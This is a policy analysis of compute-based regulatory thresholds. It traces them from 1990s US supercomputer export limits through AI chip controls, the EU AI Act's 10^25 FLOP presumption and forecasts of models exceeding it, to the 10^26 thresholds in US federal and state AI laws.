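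These premises set a lower and an upper bound on the limit. The lower bound is the highest performance that governments can no longer control, because requiring licenses below that level adds paperwork without keeping the machines from anyone. The upper bound is the performance at which the sensitive uses begin. A limit between the two is defensible. If commercial progress raises the lower bound above the upper one, no limit satisfies all the premises, and the government should drop the control.

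To estimate the lower bound, the Stanford study looked at a computer's power, size and entry price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether it sold them through resellers. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on the open market, because by then customers were replacing it and the maker no longer knew where the old machines went. On this basis, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable in 1995, and those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American national security programs ran on computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others on computers of 10,000 or more.

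A rise from about 4,500 to 7,000 MTOPS in two years is growth of 1.25× a year. At that rate, the bounds would cross about 1.6 years later, around 1999, when the lower bound reached 10,000. Programs that needed more than 10,000 MTOPS could still have justified a higher limit for a while.

In January 2001 President Clinton called for an end to the controls, saying they lacked a meaningful standard. He kept them because the 1997 law required it. Two years later, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law. The method included a condition for dropping the controls, but the executive branch had no power to act on it.

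### GAO's objections

GAO found little evidence behind the lower bound. The Stanford study hadn't calculated what control would cost, and its criteria were vague. For example, the number of units at which a model of computer became hard to track could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also couldn't explain why they set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study said computers below 4,000 MTOPS already could not be controlled.

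GAO and Commerce disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO looked for foreign suppliers and found few, because American companies dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Commerce called this an outdated Cold War test, because in a global market buyers could also get American machines through resellers. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had illegally obtained 17 American computers, which supports Commerce's point, but one case doesn't show how many machines reached buyers this way, and neither side had measured it. In testimony in 2000, GAO added that no law or regulation contained the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", on which the 1999 increase in the limit depended.

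A more basic problem was that the upper bound was based on the computers American programs used, not the minimum they needed. The government had asked the Stanford researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with these computers but didn't have the data they needed, so they reported American usage instead. Engineers tend to use the fastest computer they can get. As American laboratories bought faster machines, the apparent upper bound would therefore rise, even if a rival could do the same work on a slower computer.

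The 1997 law required the President to justify each increase in the limit with a report on foreign availability, all significant military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO judged every justification inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report for the 28,000 level covered 22 military uses, although Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had listed 172 that ran on computers up to that speed.

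The 190,000 level had the weakest support. The government expected ten named companies to be selling 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) contacted all ten and found only one that made them. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the level on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

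The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but said buyers could get around any limit on single machines by linking smaller ones. GAO had made much the same argument in 2000, when it called the system ineffective because groups had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts. In 2002 GAO put more weight on how hard it was to run clusters, and cited a Defense Department finding that they didn't match a single high-performance computer. Both points can be true, since adding up processor speeds overstates what a cluster can do. But they lead to different policies, because a higher limit gives buyers something they couldn't easily build only if clusters are poor substitutes for single machines.

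### What the waiting period did

The 1997 law also delayed changes to the notification level until six months after the President's report to Congress. The civilian licence level rose to 12,300 MTOPS immediately in July 1999, but the notification level stayed at 2,000 until early 2000. By October 1999, a single AMD Athlon processor was rated at 2,130 MTOPS and a Motorola G4 at 2,469. An exporter selling an ordinary one-processor computer to China could therefore have to notify Commerce and wait ten days. The next notification level, 12,500, took effect on 14 August 2000, and the President announced its replacement sixteen days later.

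Congress shortened the waiting period in October 2000, and by 2006 a change of level required a 60-day wait. If chips improve 1.5× a year, they gain about 22% in six months and 7% in 60 days. Officials could have allowed for either gain by setting the level slightly higher, so the waiting period does little to explain why the licence limit stayed at 7,000 for almost four years.

The wait before a new limit took effect made officials rely more on forecasts, because a limit based on products already on sale would be out of date by then. Much of the information about future products came from manufacturers, which wanted a higher limit. For the 190,000 limit, Commerce could have run its own study of foreign supply, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources.

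Other countries raised their limits more slowly. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that decided by consensus which goods to control. In 2002 the other members' limit was still 28,000, so American companies could sell a wider range of machines without a licence than their competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that Wassenaar revisions of December 2002 raised the common limit to 190,000.

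### Changing the unit

By then the unit, MTOPS, had become a problem because its formula ranked computers incorrectly, which raising the limit couldn't fix. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had started to perform in large quantities for video and sound. This overstated these processors' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for military work.

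The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = Σ W × R

R is the peak rate in trillions of operations a second, and W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Under the new limit of 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a licence if its peak rate exceeded 0.83 trillion operations a second, while other machines needed one above 2.5 trillion. Officials used a projection of a 0.0384 WT chip for late 2007, and 20 such chips would have exceeded the limit.

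The limit of 190,000 MTOPS can't be converted exactly to WT, so the threshold's growth rate can't be calculated across the change to 0.75 WT. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) gives a rough comparison. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since the 2002 rise, 28 would no longer need a licence under the new limit. GAO also found that officials hadn't documented why they chose 0.75 over other levels. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical when computing changed so quickly, and that many of the older exported machines were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the United States might still be useful to another country's military.

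The rewrite also revealed forgotten thresholds. One procedural rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a certain review, and officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit. An anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, the level of a 386, so it covered practically every computer. That may be the intention for an embargo, but a limit meant to single out supercomputers would be useless at that level. Officials kept revising the performance limit under the new unit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised it again in 2016 after another report to Congress.

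### Limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department set limits for individual AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second.

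Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Its next-generation counterpart, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, scores about 16,000, more than three times the processing limit, but its slower links kept it legal. General progress had carried products past the limit in the 1990s, whereas Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the rule by changing only the quantity that was easiest to give up.

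The October 2023 revision removed the data-exchange condition and required a licence for any chip whose score, renamed total processing performance, was at least 4,800. To stop companies from dividing a large chip into several small ones, the rule also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the A100's is about 6.0. A further band covered some weaker chips, including those of moderate density with a score of at least 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that threshold.

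In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, and in July it said it would grant licences for the chip. (The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which Commerce dropped that May, would have used total processing performance for national quotas and set a threshold for model weights.) In January 2026 Commerce kept 4,800 as the level that triggers a licence but relaxed its policy on granting licences for China. It would now consider applications case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, met both conditions.

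## The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union wrote its 10^25 FLOP threshold into the AI Act but gave the European Commission, its executive body, the power to change the number without a new law. American officials could also raise their computer limit whenever they thought the market had overtaken it, yet they once left it unchanged for almost four years. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when only about four known models had passed 10^25 FLOP. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

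### The rules in Articles 51 and 52

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

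The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lists some of the criteria: the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess whether a designated model still presents systemic risks. Article 52 also lets providers of models above the threshold argue that their model is an exception.

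Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Erben and colleagues estimate in one passage that a developer learns this one to three weeks before the main training run, and in another that it is three to four weeks before. On either estimate, the notice would arrive within about two weeks of the start of training, before there is a finished model to test. They therefore recommend further reports after training and when the model is final.

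The provider also has to know which computation to count. Recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model). Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data because a developer can reuse it for other models, but they acknowledge that the recital supports counting it. They would also leave out failed experiments and count only the computation used to produce the final model.

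A developer can add up chip time or estimate training compute from the model's design. The usual formula for the second method is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are fragments of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, and they suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could fall below the threshold by the other.

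### A definition that moves and a number that doesn't

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the compute threshold for presuming that a model meets it stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it. Suppose a company trains a new model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities, but it is unlikely to match the most advanced models. By mid-2025, xAI had already used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on Grok-3, some 40 times as much.

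The legislators expected this problem. Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change as technology and industry do. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading models. The definition in Article 3(64) supports raising it, because it compares each model with the most advanced models of the time. But under recital 111 the threshold should also predict systemic risk, which fits a fixed level of capability better. Article 51 doesn't specify which aim takes priority, so the Commission has to choose.

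### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The effect of leaving the threshold unchanged depends on how many models exceed it. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had more than 450 entries with estimated training compute. They fitted the forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They excluded 2024 because models enter the database some months after release, and many of that year's smaller models seemed to be missing.

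They began with the total compute available for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3× a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean for the *AI 2027* scenario gave 3.4× a year for all AI work. Dean's figure combines a 2.25× yearly increase in computing capacity with a 1.5× increase in the share of it that AI developers use. Kumar and Manning gave his estimate three times the weight of the historical one:

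0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 4.1× a year

They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Developers would use the rest to run models and do experiments.

To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, Kumar and Manning used a pattern that held in every year from 2017 to 2023. If M is the size of the year's largest training run, the share of compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is

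A(m) = (m/M)^k

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k = 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest receive 90% of the compute, and those in the next order of magnitude down receive 9%.

The forecast also needs s, the share of all training compute that the largest run uses. The total is then M/s. A typical model in the top order of magnitude has a size of about M/√10, or 0.32M, so the number of models in it is roughly

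0.9 × (M/s) / (0.32M) = 2.8/s

This is about 6 models if the largest run takes half of the compute and 57 if it takes a twentieth. In the data, the share was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning drew the share from a range of 5% to 50% and favoured lower values because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. Their middle value of about 16% gives 18 models. That is close to their median count of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run to date, which stays at 14 to 16 a year.

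The results below come from 1,000 runs of the simulation, with different growth rates and values of k and s. The last two columns show how much each median rises during the year.

| End of year | Models above 10^25, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26, median (90% interval) | Added above 10^25 | Added above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 22 | 7 |
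| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 32 | 17 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 40 | 23 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 48 | 34 |

Each year adds more models above 10^25 FLOP than the last, but percentage growth slows from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028. The 48 models added in 2028 fit the arithmetic above. The largest runs would by then be around 10^28 FLOP, three orders of magnitude above the EU's threshold, and 16 models in each order of magnitude makes 48.

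Other reasonable assumptions change the total a good deal. Giving equal weight to the two growth rates raises the 2028 median from 165 to 195. Using Epoch AI's much higher estimates of the share of compute that goes to training raises it to 221. (An appendix prints exactly the same figures for a moderate shift of compute towards smaller models. One of the two tables is probably a copying error.)

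An attempt to correct for small models missing from the database causes the largest change. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, more of the compute goes to small models, and the median becomes 359, with an interval of 205 to 637. The correction matters because by 2028 10^25 will be far below the largest runs, in the range where the database is least complete, and it makes 165 look more like a minimum than a central estimate.

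Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to past years and comparing the results with what happened. For the end of 2023, it gave medians of 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, 22 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25, while the database contained 54, 19 and 4. All 24 historical counts they checked fell within the 90% intervals, including those for models near the largest training run.

This test is fairly easy to pass, although Kumar and Manning call the result considerable evidence for the forecast. They chose the ranges for k and s using data from the same years, and four of the 24 counts were zeros that the method could hardly get wrong. The 2024 figure is a slightly better check because they didn't fit the model to that year. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 run to match the database.

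The forecast's totals also don't equal the number of models that the Act covers. A developer may never offer its model in Europe, and it was unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. The forecast could also undercount, because it leaves out companies that may take on duties of their own by substantially modifying someone else's model.

### What outsiders can count

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP up to about mid-2025. That count is already within Kumar and Manning's forecast interval for the end of 2025, which starts at 32. Epoch AI also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it can't rule out. Two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, would be a third. Kumar and Manning forecast 7 models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, with an interval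 of 3 to 11. Because the list stops in mid-2025, it can't be used to test their 2026 forecasts of 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26.

Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. OpenAI made four of them (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) and Google made the other four (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3). Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' access to hardware. It rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the count of two models above 10^26 may be wrong.

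When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Models very close to the threshold are hard to classify even with good information. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and the legal presumption applies only above 10^25.

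Missing figures affect forecasts too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found training compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. Epoch AI notes in *Data on AI Models* that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers publish. The Commission should be able to count more accurately, since providers must notify it of models above the threshold.

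Epoch AI also made a projection, starting from spending on the largest training run instead of total compute. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. This is close to Kumar and Manning's projection of 24, but both projections rely on the same database, so any gaps in it would affect both. Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on training compute must either work for a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time.

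### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues, writing as outside experts, recommended a threshold of 10^26. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published their study with a notice that its recommendations are not the Commission's position.

They see efficiency gains as the main reason to lower the threshold, and society's adaptation and the regulator's limited capacity as reasons to raise it. They also worry that a low threshold would make it harder for research institutions and smaller developers to enter the market. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

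Each review would cover how many models the threshold captures, how much more capable recent models have become, what researchers know about efficiency gains, and the results of evaluations of the captured models. If those evaluations repeatedly found little risk, the regulator should raise the threshold, but well-documented evidence of serious risk would weigh against raising it.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that regular reviews have drawbacks. Companies could time their training runs around a review or choose what to disclose to influence the result, and six months may be too long to wait after a sudden advance. In their summary they recommend reviews at fixed intervals, but in the main text they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The two recommendations are compatible, because a permanent body could carry out the scheduled reviews and call extra ones when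 needed. Erben and colleagues also discuss tying the threshold to the largest known training run, which would adjust it automatically but make planning harder for developers.

Their aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models provides a rough test for a threshold of 10^26. In mid-2025 that threshold would have covered Grok-3, perhaps Claude Opus 4, and an unknown number of the eight models without compute figures, or at most 10 of the models on Epoch AI's list. On Kumar and Manning's median projections, developers would add 17 models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. So 10^26 would suit the aim in 2026 but start to include too many models in 2027. Raising the threshold once would help the Commission only briefly, and it would have to keep raising it.

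### The case for leaving the number alone

A developer decides the size of a training run months before it has a model to release. Erben and colleagues say a run takes two to six months and warn against changing the rules partway through. A fixed threshold lets a developer know its duties when it commits the money. This argument is strongest against lowering the threshold, which could impose duties on models already in training or on sale. Raising it would relieve developers of duties, although those that had hired staff and built procedures to comply might feel they had wasted the money.

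The Act also has ways to correct for a badly placed threshold. The Commission can designate a strong model below 10^25, and the provider of a weak model above it can argue for an exception. For this reason, Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. But both corrections take up officials' time, and designating a model is harder than granting an exception. A provider below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission must first find out that its model deserves attention. With a threshold of 10^26, this would be true of most of the models on Epoch AI's list.

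Including too many models may add little work if the extra models turn out to be harmless. A careful provider already evaluates its models and protects them from theft, and the Commission can inspect a model but doesn't have to inspect every one. Kumar and Manning suggest that instead of reducing the number of models covered, governments could make the duties lighter for less risky models and hire more staff. This would preserve the notifications while concentrating the expensive evaluations on a few models.

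The argument is less convincing if officials have to examine most of the models in detail. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes five people three months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, enough to occupy 40 people full-time, and 48 in 2028, enough for 60. A threshold of 10^26 would reduce the staff needed to 21 people in 2026 and about 43 in 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore roughly halve the work in 2026, but by 2028 the workload would be slightly larger than it would have been in 2026 under the 10^25 threshold.

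These numbers are large for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people, who also have to cover research, innovation policy and the rest of the AI Act. An amending regulation in 2026 added to the Office's responsibilities by centralising the enforcement of rules for certain general-purpose AI systems there, according to Mondaq's legal summary *EU AI Act*. Erben and colleagues asked how many models the authorities could realistically evaluate, which they thought the Commission would need to know before choosing a threshold. If the Commission can evaluate only ten models a year, it will need another way to select them under either threshold, because both will soon cover more than ten.

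### Whether the Commission has changed it

The Commission had not amended the threshold by autumn 2026, and there was no public sign of a draft amendment. Holistic AI, a compliance company that checks its copy of the EU AI Act against the official version, describes Article 51 as unchanged since adoption.

The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which is based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. In the same note, the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. If these are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, postponing work on them weakens one of the better arguments for keeping the threshold unchanged.

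In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. He wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months, consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast for the year. He saw the Commission's decision as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without becoming unpredictable.

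Two other changes to the rules did not alter the 10^25 threshold. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. According to The Stack, they use a lower level of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. Models above 10^23 FLOP are subject to transparency and copyright duties, while the safety and security requirements apply only to the most advanced models. The guidelines could not have changed the 10^25 threshold, because Article 51 requires a delegated act for that, a formal measure that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

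The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, mainly by postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for and not on how much compute was used to train it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, neither suspended nor delayed the duties on general-purpose models. Within a week of that date, the Commission could impose fines for breaching duties that still depended on a threshold from 2023. Article 51 sets no date for reviewing that threshold, so the Commission can decide when a change is necessary.

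## The 10^26 threshold in United States law

American measures on advanced AI have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's level. President Biden introduced this threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it was the first compute threshold in operation anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but three states now have the same threshold in law.

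### One number in six measures

Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about their security measures and safety tests if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

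In 2024, California's legislature added a cost test in SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether a threshold should depend on cost and computations, or whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks instead.

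In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the threshold in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) explains that the rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of certain closed models' weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

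California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report on each new one and report serious safety incidents. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

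New York's RAISE Act originally combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million training cost, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Lawmakers then rewrote it to follow California, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has California's compute threshold and revenue condition. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has both as well. Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

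| Measure | Level and what counts towards it | Money condition | Who may revise it, and how often | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations in training; 10^23 for biological sequence models | None | Secretary of Commerce, as needed | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 in training; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
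| AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 in training, closed-weight models only | None | Commerce Department, no schedule; one exemption would move by itself | Abandoned May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature, with yearly recommendations due from 1 January 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
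| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from January 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly recommendations due from 1 January 2029 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The state laws count the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Most public estimates cover only the final pre-training run. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore above the threshold, though a typical estimate would put it below.

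Under California's and New York's definitions, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute on a model to meet the 10^26 threshold. A small firm that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune someone else's 2 × 10^26-operation model should therefore have no duties under either law.

### From future models to current ones

When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing 5× a year, a rate that would bring them to the threshold in about a year. The first publicly known model above it, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, less than sixteen months after the order and a few weeks after Trump revoked it. So no model publicly known to exceed the order's main threshold was released while the order was in force,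 although xAI was presumably training Grok-3 during that time.

Transformer describes how a government can use a threshold above every existing model. The government sets it between the compute of GPT-4 and the compute that the next generation will probably need, because nobody yet knows what models above that line can do. It has developers test every model above the line for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the government raises the line and waits for the next generation.

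The 2023 order and all three statutes use the same words, "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", but the states did not copy the instruction to raise the number after each round of tests. No model had passed the threshold in 2023. By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, Grok-3 and Grok 4 had passed it and were on sale. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026.

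Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 is clear about which aim its threshold serves. The legislature states in the findings that it wants to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It adds that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require further legislation. On that reasoning, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, and a separate law should address dangerous capabilities that spread to models trained with less compute.

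Leaving the threshold unchanged also creates less of a burden in the United States than in Europe. A company with ten models above 10^26 writes one risk framework, and in Illinois it pays for one audit a year. It needs ten transparency reports, but the documentation that developers already publish with their models can serve as those reports. The burden grows mainly when new companies pass the threshold, which happens more slowly than new models are released.

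### The California Report's advice on thresholds

Newsom had asked for expert advice in the month he vetoed SB 1047. In a chapter on scoping, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, including its training compute
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
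- the model's impact, for example how many businesses use it

Their default is to pick the measure that matches the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt firms by headcount or revenue, but one concerned about misuse should look at test results for the relevant capabilities.

This advice has practical limits. A developer can't know a model's test results before training it or its usage before releasing it, and by the time these are known, it is too late to impose rules about training data. Some quantities are also hard to define or impossible for outsiders to check. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law as a warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them.

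Like Heim and Koessler, they see training compute as at best a first filter, and they add that it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. They are also wary of generic developer-level thresholds, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small companies by headcount, while a size test could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying out AI. They find test results and observed impact more promising, but nobody has agreed on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it.

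More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Many stressed that thresholds must adapt. Those who discussed compute thresholds all saw significant flaws in them but disagreed about whether to keep them. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

SB 53 cites the report but relies on compute and revenue, the kinds of measure the report cautions against. Combining them removes one problem, because a large company in another industry has no duties unless it also trains a model above 10^26 operations. But an influential developer with little revenue can still fall below the revenue threshold.

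### Who can change the number

The figures in Executive Order 14110 were defaults that applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order required the secretary to keep up to date. An official with this power can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. But a new administration can undo the last one's rules just as quickly. The Diffusion rule, for example, lasted only four months.

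SB 53 leaves the decision to update its definitions to the legislature, with advice from California's Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the law. It must also consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are close to the practical concerns in the California Report, and compute meets them better than test scores do. I therefore think the department is more likely to recommend a higher number than a different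 measure, although it may recommend either.

A recommendation has no legal effect until lawmakers act on it. California statutes normally take effect on the first of January after they pass, so a bill based on the first report would probably change the threshold in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the largest training run grows 5× a year, it would grow nearly 40-fold in that time.

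New York and Illinois have weaker review clauses that start later. Their yearly reports must include recommended updates to the law, "if any", but the clauses don't single out the definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a separate bill, would have required a state department to review the definitions, but the Senate sent it back to committee in May 2026. New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the act gives it no explicit power to change the definition of a frontier model.

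The different schedules could also leave the laws with different thresholds. If California alone moved to 10^27, its law would no longer cover a model at 3 × 10^26, but the other two still would. The developer would gain little, because it would still have to prepare much the same documents. New York gave up its own tests to match California, which suggests that lawmakers value a shared threshold. That is a fair reason not to change it one state at a time.

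### An exemption that moves by itself

Only the Diffusion rule's level could have changed without a decision by officials or legislators, because the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The reasoning resembles that behind Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's lower bound for computer exports, which was the level of performance that governments could no longer control.

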